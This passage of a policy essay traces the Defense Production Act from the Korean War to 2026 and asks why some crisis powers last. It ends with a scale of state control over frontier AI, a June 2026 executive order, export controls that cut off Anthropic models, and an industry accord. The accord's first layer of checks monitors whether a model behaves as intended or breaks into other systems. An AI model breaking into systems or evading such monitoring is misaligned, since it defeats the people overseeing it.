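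- **Protection from lawsuits (section 707).** This is the rule from 1942 that a company owes no damages for breaking a contract to obey an order.
- **Voluntary agreements (section 708).** Congress rewrote this antitrust protection in 1975.
- **Foreign-investment review (section 721).** The president can block a foreign takeover of an American company that threatens national security.

Foreign-investment review is the most powerful of the four, and it has almost nothing to do with Korea. President Gerald Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States in 1975, mainly to monitor investment. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers by adding a section to the Defense Production Act.

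The Treasury chairs the committee, which includes the Defense, Commerce and Justice departments among others. It has 45 days to review a deal and usually another 45 to investigate any risk it finds. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions, or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Courts cannot review the president's findings. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some minority stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data.

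The 1990 lapse also interrupted the section 721 power, which Congress had created only two years earlier. When Congress renewed the act in 1991, it removed that section's end date. The annual defense law of December 2025 added a separate title to the act, which restricts American investment in certain Chinese technologies, including AI. In both cases Congress added a new kind of control to a Korean War statute, though it could have passed a separate law.

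### What H.R. 7688 would change

In February 2026 Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to rewrite much of the act. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April. The table compares current law with the committee's version of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), with some details from the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

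| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |
| Test for a priority order | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" |
| Controlling the general distribution of a material among civilians | The material must be scarce and essential to defense | Also requires a declared emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Controls last one year, plus up to 180 days |
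| Government shares in companies | The act does not mention them | Less than 15 percent of a company, and only if private investors will not provide the money on reasonable terms |
| Large purchases and subsidies under Title III | Congress must approve those above $50 million, but the president can often waive this | The government must notify Congress of those above $100 million, with no waiver |
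| Unspent money the act's fund can carry over | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Manager of the fund | Secretary of defense | Secretary of the treasury |
| Maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The maximum fine under Title I has not changed since 1950.

The bill's new condition, a declared emergency or disaster, applies to the clause on civilian distribution, which Congress wrote in 1953. The Defense Department could therefore go on placing priority orders without a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads the condition as limiting all priority orders, but the bill's wording does not support this.

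The limit on government shares responds to a July 2025 deal in which the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. The purchase put the department on course to become the company's largest shareholder. Officials relied on Title III, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases and subsidies but does not mention shares. The bill would restrict such deals but also confirm that the act permits them.

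Overall, the bill would make the act more durable. It would tighten the rules on civilian controls, make it easier to finance companies, add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, and give the act's administrators their own budget. A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, affect defense. No senator had introduced a matching bill by August. But in June, House members drafted much the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to a document at the House Rules Committee (2026), so parts of it could still pass that way.

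### The laws that depended on Truman's emergency

While Truman's emergency stayed in force, other laws came to depend on it, sometimes for purposes that he had not imagined.

The most important measure was the freeze on Chinese and North Korean assets in the United States. Truman imposed it on 17 December 1950, the day after he proclaimed a national emergency, using the foreign-property title of the First War Powers Act. The Treasury created a Division of Foreign Assets Control to run the freeze. The department had run a similar office during the Second World War and closed it afterwards, so the Korean War mostly revived an old function.

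In 1963 the Kennedy administration used the same emergency, declared in 1950 after China intervened in Korea, as the legal basis for its asset controls on Cuba. In 1977 Congress restricted the underlying law to wartime but let existing programs continue if the president renewed them each year. The controls on North Korea stayed under that law until 2008, and those on Cuba remain under it.

The emergency also strengthened the Invention Secrecy Act, which Truman signed in February 1952. The act lets defense agencies review patent applications and ask the patent office to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. The inventor then cannot receive a patent, disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad, but can ask for compensation. The government can do this even if it did not help fund the work.

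Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act normally last one year, and the government must review each order before renewing it. During a national emergency, however, orders stay in force until six months after the emergency ends. Truman's emergency therefore kept them in force without annual renewal until 1979. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

The Korean War was only partly responsible for this law. Congress had passed temporary versions in 1917 and 1940, and the second was about to expire because the state of war with Japan was formally ending. The fighting in Korea and the wider rearmament gave Congress good reason to replace it with a permanent one. This is the clearest case of a 1940s wartime control becoming permanent law during the Korean War.

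Congress began to examine these standing powers only in the 1970s. Senators Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, and Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, opposed the war in Vietnam and had learned that an old emergency law might let the president keep paying for troops even if Congress cut off the money. In 1973 they led a special Senate committee on ending the national emergency. The committee soon found that four emergencies were still in effect: Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Truman's of 1950, and two that Nixon had proclaimed, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. It counted about 470 provisions of law that gave the president extra powers in an emergency.

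Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 14 September 1976. It ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies after two years, so those under Truman's lasted until September 1978. For new emergencies, the president must name the laws he intends to use and renew the emergency each year. Congress gave itself the power to end an emergency without his signature, but the Supreme Court ruled out that method in 1983. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which he can veto.

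The reform ended Truman's emergency, but presidents still keep emergencies in force for years. Dozens are in force in 2026, and the oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. Most authorize financial sanctions, and the Treasury office that began by freezing Chinese assets in 1950 administers nearly all of those sanctions.

### What became of the agencies

Most of the agencies that ran the Korean mobilization disappeared within a year of the armistice, but other bodies inherited much of their work.

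| Korean War body | What happened to it | Who does similar work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Defense Mobilization | Merged with the civil defense agency in 1958 | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| Defense Production Administration | Closed in February 1953. The Office of Defense Mobilization took its functions | Several departments |
| National Production Authority | Gave way to a new Commerce Department agency in October 1953 | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security |
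| Defense Materials Procurement Agency | Closed in 1953. The General Services Administration took over its purchases | Defense Department, which runs the stockpile |
| Economic Stabilization Agency, with its price and wage bodies | Closed in 1953 | Nobody |
| Treasury's Division of Foreign Assets Control | Became the Office of Foreign Assets Control in 1962 | The same office |

FEMA descends only loosely from the Office of Defense Mobilization. In 1953 the mobilization office absorbed the National Security Resources Board, a planning body created before the war. After the 1958 merger it changed its name twice and lost most civil defense work to the Pentagon. Nixon abolished what remained in 1973 and divided its duties among several departments. President Jimmy Carter brought many of those duties together in FEMA in 1979, and FEMA has been part of the Department of Homeland Security since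 2003.

FEMA is now mainly a disaster relief agency. It used the Defense Production Act extensively during the COVID-19 pandemic, and later acknowledged that it might not have had enough trained staff for the work. No official below the president now has authority over industry comparable to Charles E. Wilson's in 1951.

Congress tried to rebuild some central coordination in 2009, when it set up a Defense Production Act Committee of senior officials and told the president to appoint an executive director. No president did, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2014. The committee's main job is to report on the use of Title I. H.R. 7688 would revive the executive director post and give it to the White House budget director.

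The way the government divides the powers has lasted better. President Barack Obama's 2012 order still splits priorities and allocations by type of resource, much as Truman's did in 1950. Agriculture handles food, Energy handles power and fuel, and Transportation handles civil transport. Health and Human Services handles medical supplies, Defense handles water, and Commerce again handles the rest.

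The Bureau of Industry and Security is the closest successor to the National Production Authority. It administers the rules for rated orders and can require companies to answer surveys about their production. It also licenses exports of advanced chips, under a different set of laws.

### Money

Defense spending fell after the armistice but stayed far above its prewar level. Outlays reached their low in fiscal 1956, at about $42.5 billion, more than three times the $13.7 billion of fiscal 1950. Adjusted for inflation, they have never returned to the 1950 level. The Korean War caused the initial increase, but the rivalry with the Soviet Union and later wars kept spending from falling back.

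The United States kept a much larger military than it had before Korea, but defense spending eventually fell below its prewar share of the economy. It was about 10 percent of national output in fiscal 1956 and less than the prewar 5 percent by the late 1970s. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends more than $1 trillion, which it gives as 3.22 percent of output.

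Congress gave the Defense Production Act's fund about $952 million from fiscal 2010 to 2019. Since fiscal 2020, it has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of this, $10 billion came from a 2021 pandemic relief law.

Even $13.1 billion is too low, because it counts only the five laws that the Congressional Research Service names and leaves out money in ordinary annual defense budgets. Levin counted at least $4.4 billion for the fund through June 2025, excluding the pandemic money. Adding that $10 billion and another $1 billion from a July 2025 law brings the total to over $15 billion.

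The Defense Department has requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 under the Defense Production Act. The largest parts are $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. By comparison, the $2 billion that Congress allowed for Title III loans and purchases in 1950 would be worth about $27 billion in 2026 prices. If Congress agreed, the act would again have money on the scale of the Korean mobilization, after decades with a small fraction of that. But Congress and the administration had not settled the defense budget by early December, so the request is not evidence of lasting spending.

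### Practice

The rated order is the most routine practice that survives from 1950. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year, in war and peace. Most companies that receive one would have taken the work anyway, and the rating matters only if a supplier cannot fill every order on time. The government revived this Second World War method for the Korean War, and this time the military kept using it afterward.

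Civilian agencies began using the Defense Production Act's priority ratings much later. After the hurricanes of 2017, FEMA issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months to build housing and repair electrical systems. In April 2020 the health department used the same power for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. President Joe Biden used Title I of the act in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula.

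Allocation, the stronger half of Title I, was not used continuously in this way. The government stopped dividing up metals for the whole economy after Korea, and nothing like the Controlled Materials Plan exists today. FEMA's allocation of scarce medical supplies in 2020 showed that the power still worked after decades of near disuse, but it covered only a few products for a limited time.

Title III was dormant for even longer. The government appears not to have used it from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, although Congress kept renewing it. An observer in 1980 could reasonably have concluded that this part of the Korean mobilization was finished. The Defense Department later returned to it slowly, with four active projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024.

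## Why some crisis powers last and others end

In 1953 Congress let price controls and requisition powers lapse but kept priority ratings, which the Defense Department still uses routinely. Scholars have offered at least five explanations for why some crisis powers last. Most of these explanations are about the growth of government in general, so they are sometimes vague about particular powers, but each implies something about which powers should outlast a war.

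### The ratchet and displacement effects

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), that government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. This is called the *ratchet effect*. It is measured against the size government would have reached without the crisis, because government was usually growing anyway. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and adds $2 billion each year. Without a war, it would spend $110 billion after five years. If a five-year war raises spending to $180 billion and it then falls to $125 billion, the ratchet effect is $15 billion. If it falls to $108 billion, there is no ratchet effect, even though the government spends more than it did before the war.

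Higgs thinks governments take new powers in a crisis partly to hide costs. The public wants fast action, but buying everything at market prices would require taxes high enough to turn people against the policy. Officials therefore draft soldiers, cap prices and require companies to fill government orders first, all of which impose costs that don't appear on a tax bill.

When the crisis ends, some of the new agencies, laws and court rulings remain, and people have got used to controls they once feared. Higgs's *Government Growth* gives two examples from the 1940s: New York City's rent controls, and the Employment Act of 1946, which committed the federal government to managing the national economy.

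If Higgs is right, each crisis should make the next set of controls easier to impose. Congress did pass the Defense Production Act within two months in 1950, copying much of it from wartime law. But price controls fit his theory less well, because most American adults had lived under them in the Second World War and the experience seems to have made the controls less popular.

Higgs's theory allows for both outcomes. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research group at George Mason University, explains that in his framework a crisis alone is not enough to expand government, because the ideological climate can also hold government back. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the climate can always be inferred from whether a power survived. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure the climate before knowing the outcome.

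The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had made a narrower argument in 1961, which they called the *displacement effect*. It covers only government spending, not powers such as copper rationing. In normal times, the level of tax that voters consider tolerable limits what a government can spend, and a war raises that limit. Pistoresi (2024), in *Does War Make States*, describes the result as greater "tax tolerance": people get used to the new taxes and don't want to lose the services they pay for. Total spending should therefore stay high even when military spending falls.

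Even whether defense spending stayed high after the Korean War depends on how it is measured. American spending remained well above its prewar level in dollars but eventually fell below that level as a share of national output.

### Rivalry, distrust of the state and interest groups

The political scientist Michael Desch argued in *War and Strong States, Peace and Weak States?* (1996) that a serious foreign threat makes a state broader and more cohesive, and that the state weakens again when the threat passes. On this view, crisis powers should last about as long as the rivalry does, and the Korean War mattered less than the wider four-decade rivalry with the Soviet Union.

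Defense spending roughly followed this pattern, falling from about 6 percent of output in the mid-1980s to 3 percent in 2000. But Congress renewed the Defense Production Act after the Soviet Union collapsed and gave it new purposes. Rivalry also cannot explain why Congress dropped price controls in 1953 but kept priority ratings, since the Soviet threat was the same for both.

Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm apply the ratchet effect to rivalry in a study of American and Chinese foreign policy since the 1970s. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025) summarizes their argument that when one government expands its powers, the other sees a new crisis and expands its own. Neither has much chance to cut back, so the ratchet should be stronger than after a single war.

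The Cold War only partly supports this. The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and shrank by roughly a quarter over the next two decades, while the rivalry with the Soviet Union continued. Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall treat nuclear weapons as a ratchet driven first by Nazi Germany and then by the Soviet Union, but they need to add ideology to explain the reduction.

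In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg asked why four decades of Cold War rivalry had not turned the United States into a heavily controlled society. He argued that Americans distrusted central power and that their political system gave opponents many chances to block it. Plans for universal military training, detailed industrial planning and high permanent taxes ran into this resistance. The United States was left with a large military that bought its weapons and much of its research from private companies. Friedberg's account implies that coercive powers will fade, leaving contracts and subsidies.

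Friedberg's argument that Americans resist coercion fits the end of price controls and requisition very well, but it doesn't explain the coercion that lasted. Companies still have to accept rated orders, the Treasury can still freeze foreign assets, and the government drafted young men until 1973. The Title III subsidies also went unused for nearly two decades while the military kept issuing compulsory ratings. Friedberg is probably right that Americans resist coercion when they notice it, but most never notice a priority rating.

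On the *interest-group* account, a power should last if a few companies or agencies gain a lot from it and the losses are spread thinly over everyone else. The Defense Department has an obvious reason to defend priority ratings, and its suppliers get paid. The opposite was true of price ceilings in 1953. Manufacturers and cattle producers worked hard to remove them, while each shopper stood to lose only a little if they ended.

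War can also weaken interest groups. In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) contrast Higgs's view with that of the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1982 that a war can break up entrenched groups and make it easier to liberalize markets. Olson was thinking of countries such as Germany and Japan after their defeat. A limited war fought abroad leaves domestic lobbies intact, so the ordinary interest-group logic should apply to the United States.

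### What statistical tests of the ratchet found

O'Reilly and Powell tested the ratchet using data that tracked many countries from 1965 to 2010 and covered all wars in that period. They found that wars permanently expanded the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. This supports Higgs's argument about controls but is evidence against a general displacement effect on spending.

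The result is useful here because the powers in the Defense Production Act are more like regulation than spending. But most wars in those years were civil wars, and many took place in poor countries with weak governments. An average across such cases is weak evidence of what the United States keeps after fighting abroad, and it does not show which regulations last.

In an older study, *War Making and State Making* (1985), Karen Rasler and William Thompson compared wars of different sizes using long series of spending and tax figures for Britain, France, Japan and the United States. They found lasting jumps after global wars such as the two world wars, but much weaker evidence of them after smaller wars. The findings are suggestive at best because they cover only four countries and a handful of global wars, but they are a reason not to expect a limited war to have the effects of 1917 or 1941.

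For comparison, the table includes a country that stayed out of both world wars. The figures, which Higgs reproduces, show government spending as a percentage of national output.

| Year | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1996 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

Between 1913 and 1920, British government spending doubled as a share of output while neutral Sweden's barely changed, as the ratchet theory predicts. But Sweden had caught up by 1960 without fighting, and by 1996 it was far ahead. The wars apparently brought large government to Britain sooner. Higgs accepts that cities, industry and wider voting rights also made governments grow.

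Employment figures raise a similar problem. Hall and Yonk report that the federal government had 1.9 million employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. The American population more than doubled, so federal employees became a smaller share of it. State governments, which do not fight wars, grew from 1.1 million employees in 1955 to 5.4 million in 2024. War and other national crises can't explain most of that growth.

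### Seven crises compared

The table below compares Korea with other American crises. "Ten years later" means ten years after the fighting or emergency ended, except for September 2001, where it means ten years after the attacks.

| Crisis | Length | Main powers created | What remained ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 19 months | Control of railroads, food, fuel and industrial priorities, and of trade with enemies | The trade law, closer railroad regulation and higher income taxes |
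| Second World War | 3 years 9 months | Priorities, allocation, rationing, price control, requisition | Tax withholding from wages, rent control in New York City, federal control of nuclear technology |
| Korea | 3 years 1 month | The Defense Production Act, a national emergency, an asset freeze | Priorities and allocation, Title III, the emergency and the freeze |
| Vietnam | About 8 years | Few over industry. An income tax surcharge in 1968 | No surcharge or draft, and new legal limits on the president |
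| September 2001 attacks | One day, with no clear end to the emergency | Wider surveillance, federal airport screening, the Department of Homeland Security | Nearly all of it |
| COVID-19 | 3 years 3 months | Medical supply orders, an eviction ban, rapid border expulsions, mass vaccine purchases | Not known until 2033. Most of the orders had ended by 2026 |
| Iran | Since February 2026 | Findings and delegations under the Defense Production Act | Not known until at least 2036 |

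The length of a crisis is a poor predictor of whether the powers it creates will last. Vietnam was the longest of the completed wars, but it left the president with fewer powers over industry than almost any other crisis in the table. The attacks of 2001 took one morning and led to the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, with about 180,000 employees.

Higgs credits the turbulence of the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War with Medicare, Medicaid, and many environmental and antidiscrimination programs. But Johnson signed the law creating Medicare and Medicaid in July 1965, only months after the first American combat units arrived in Vietnam, so the war can't explain much of that law. The war's clearer effects were restrictions such as the War Powers Resolution of 1973 and the National Emergencies Act, which show that a crisis that discredits the government can reduce its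 powers.

The COVID-19 pandemic is harder to judge. In the same symposium, Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March call Operation Warp Speed, the federal partnership that paid six companies to develop vaccines quickly, an "emerging ratchet". They point out that the government kept funding COVID-19 vaccines after the emergency, although public use had dropped sharply. But in August 2025 the health department began canceling about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that made Warp Speed famous. Spending that depends on annual decisions can end quickly when a new administration opposes it.

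Ten years may also be too short a period for judging whether a crisis power lasts. In 1928, a decade after the First World War, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 looked like a harmless leftover, and a count of powers in active use would have missed it. But Roosevelt used the act to close every bank in the country in March 1933, and Truman used it, after Congress had amended it, to freeze Chinese assets in 1950.

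### The Iran war and the Defense Production Act in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and the conflict was still limiting global energy shipments in October. President Trump has since made findings under the Defense Production Act on munitions and fuel, but none of them requires a company to do anything.

The munitions finding, dated 11 June, cites limited production capacity and fragile supply chains (Federal Register, 2026). It lets the defense secretary arrange voluntary agreements with industry, which carry antitrust protection. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the tightest bottlenecks. The finding itself does not mention Iran, and its effect will depend on what agreements follow.

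The fuel finding of 22 October got more attention. It allows federal purchases and financial support for oil production, refining, pipelines and storage. Crude oil and diesel prices had surged since February, and Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) described the surge as a risk for Trump in the November elections.

But Congress had funded this program before the war, providing $1 billion in July 2025. Trump signed an earlier petroleum finding on 20 April 2026. Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the Energy Department needed that day's memos before it could spend the money. The finding, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), relies on an energy emergency that Trump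 declared in January 2025, 13 months before the attack on Iran.

That older emergency gave the president one of two grounds for waiving Section 303's usual conditions on Title III subsidies. The other is averting a severe shortfall in defense capability, and the April finding used both. The October version also waives the conditions, but it is directed to the defense secretary instead of the energy secretary and overrides earlier directives where they conflict, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Secretary of War to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). Trump had signed another Section 303 waiver for the Defense Department on 13 February, two weeks before the war (Federal Register, *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303*, 2026).

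The administration's spending fits the interest-group account well. Roll Call reports $42 million for the gas pipeline to New York, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, up to $425 million for 13 coal plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) lists up to $150 million more for refineries. Together these total as much as $742 million of the $1 billion. Officials announced several of the projects in October alongside Republican candidates in competitive races. Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries.

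It is far too early to know what will last. The $1 billion is available only until 30 September 2027, so the subsidies will need new money or new supporters. Changes in who can use the act may last longer. In March Trump let the energy secretary offer these incentives through a faster process, and in September the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the interior secretary similar authority. Executive orders of this kind normally stay in force until a president changes them.

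### Features that go with survival

Across these cases, the powers that lasted tended to share four features:

- Most voters barely noticed the cost. Priority ratings and frozen foreign assets affected relatively few Americans directly, while price controls and the Vietnam draft affected millions.
- An agency used the power in ordinary times and wanted to keep it. The Defense Department needed ratings for routine contracts, but no agency campaigned for requisition in 1953.
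- Congress could renew the power as part of something larger, or did not have to renew it at all. The production powers passed with the rest of the Defense Production Act in 1951 and have recently passed with stopgap budgets.
- The wording allowed new uses. Presidents applied a 1917 law on trade with enemies to American banks, and Truman's Korean emergency to Cuba.

Crisis powers lasted when someone influential wanted them extended. Sunset clauses made less difference, since price controls and priority ratings both had them. A lasting threat helped keep military spending high, but it did not determine which powers survived.

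These patterns have exceptions. The government drafted men for most of the period from 1940 to 1973, although every family with a son of the right age could see the burden. Rivalry with the Soviet Union is the most likely reason. After 2001, intelligence agencies collected Americans' phone records in bulk and wanted to continue, but Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it. An agency's support does much less to preserve a power once the public learns about it and objects.

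The evidence for the list is fairly thin. It rests on six past crises in one country, and only five of them are old enough for the ten-year test. The crises are not independent, since officials reused laws from one in the next. So few cases cannot show how much each of the four features matters. The selection also favors famous crises, which are more likely to have left something behind. For example, the Gulf War of 1991 left almost no new power over industry, and it is missing from the table.

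The best evidence comes from the Defense Production Act. The same Congress passed its seven titles during the same war and in response to the same Soviet threat, yet by mid-1953 four had ended and three remained. Differences in the war or the threat can't explain that split. Who bore the burden of a power and who wanted it renewed explain it much better, which makes these first two features the most credible, though there are only seven titles to compare.

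## Degrees of state control over AI, and those already in place

*State control of AI* means any binding government authority over how companies build, use or release frontier AI. It ranges from reporting requirements to government ownership, so a prediction that a crisis will bring "state control" is too vague to test. Such a prediction should also account for how much control the government takes without a crisis, and the United States had already taken some by December 2026.

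### A scale of control

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and plans to release it in March. The government could intervene in seven ways, listed roughly from least to most control:

1. **Duty to report.** The developer must tell officials about test results or accidents. It still makes every decision itself.
2. **Access before release.** Officials can test the model in February. They learn more than a report would tell them, but they cannot stop the release.
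3. **Conditions on release.** Officials can delay the model, limit who uses it or require changes. The developer loses the final word on its product.
4. **First call on computing capacity.** The government can have its own work run first on the company's chips. This can delay the next model as well as the current one.
5. **Security rules for staff and model files.** The government decides who may work on the model and how the company guards its *weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. These rules apply every day, even when the government has no work for the company.
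6. **Part ownership.** The government holds shares and, with enough of them, can help choose who runs the company.
7. **Seizure.** The government takes over the company or its data centers, and the owners are left with a claim for compensation.

A government with 5 percent of the shares and no vote has less influence than one that can block a release, even though ownership is higher on the list. Governments can also skip steps. Voluntary versions of these measures are not control in the strict sense, unless companies have good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

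### Reporting duties

State laws impose the binding duties to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

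There is no general federal equivalent. President Biden's 2023 order required information-sharing, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (NOTUS). OpenAI has since proposed that Congress write the state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

### The June 2026 order

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed intelligence agencies with its ability to find flaws in software. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review that works like this:

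1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

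The 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before a broader release, but the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

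Like Truman's steel order, the order cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws" without naming a statute. This standard wording is enough to direct federal agencies but not to make a private company hand over a model. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days or leaked its secrets. The law firm Paul Weiss says the benchmarks may never become public because they are classified.

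Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops agencies from using section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, which is weaker than the ban Tech Policy Press takes it to be. The clause doesn't affect agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

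### The restriction on Fable 5

On Friday 12 June the department used national security export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then disabled all access to both models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed citizenship checks.

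The Commerce Department's power over exports normally comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not expire. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from ordinary court review. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, far more than the penalties under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

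The department relaxed the controls on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. "Alignment" could mean a technical fix, a limit on customers or something else.

### From a voluntary review to de facto licensing

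OpenAI had a milder experience. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". By 8 July, the administration had cleared a broad release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that month that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

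All this happened before the framework required by the June order existed. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met technology companies the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) then reported that the framework would leave out cheaper open models, whose weights anyone can download.

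Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner listed basic facts that were still unknown, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share a covered model with a foreign government.

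Adam Conner sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes Trump. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But in his view the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. He thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which had also been fighting the Pentagon in court. He worries that a president could secretly favor one developer or give one political party early access to a model.

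Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. An article in War on the Rocks instead argues that the voluntary approach is failing and that the country needs the standing review body the June order was written to avoid. One reason it gives is that customers will turn to cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good if American ones can become unavailable without warning.

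"Licensing" accurately describes what happened in June, when the government stopped one model and delayed another. It is less clear whether the word fits the August framework, because few people outside the government and the largest companies know what the framework requires. No law makes a developer wait for approval, and makers of open models apparently do not have to take part. But a company that had watched a rival lose its best product for 19 days would be reckless to ignore a request from the same officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that the voluntary process could become something companies felt they had to follow. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google it probably has, although a president could drop it as quickly as it appeared.

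### The September order and the industry accord

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which changes the government's term for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that federal agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites and policy documents. The new term covers exactly what American law already defined as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old name.

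The order places no duty on AI developers. It instructs Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new legal definition for Congress within 60 days. That instruction is the part most likely to matter later, because if Congress replaced the existing definition with the new one, other laws could cover different systems.

The same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Stanciuc's article runs the two together.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

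- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

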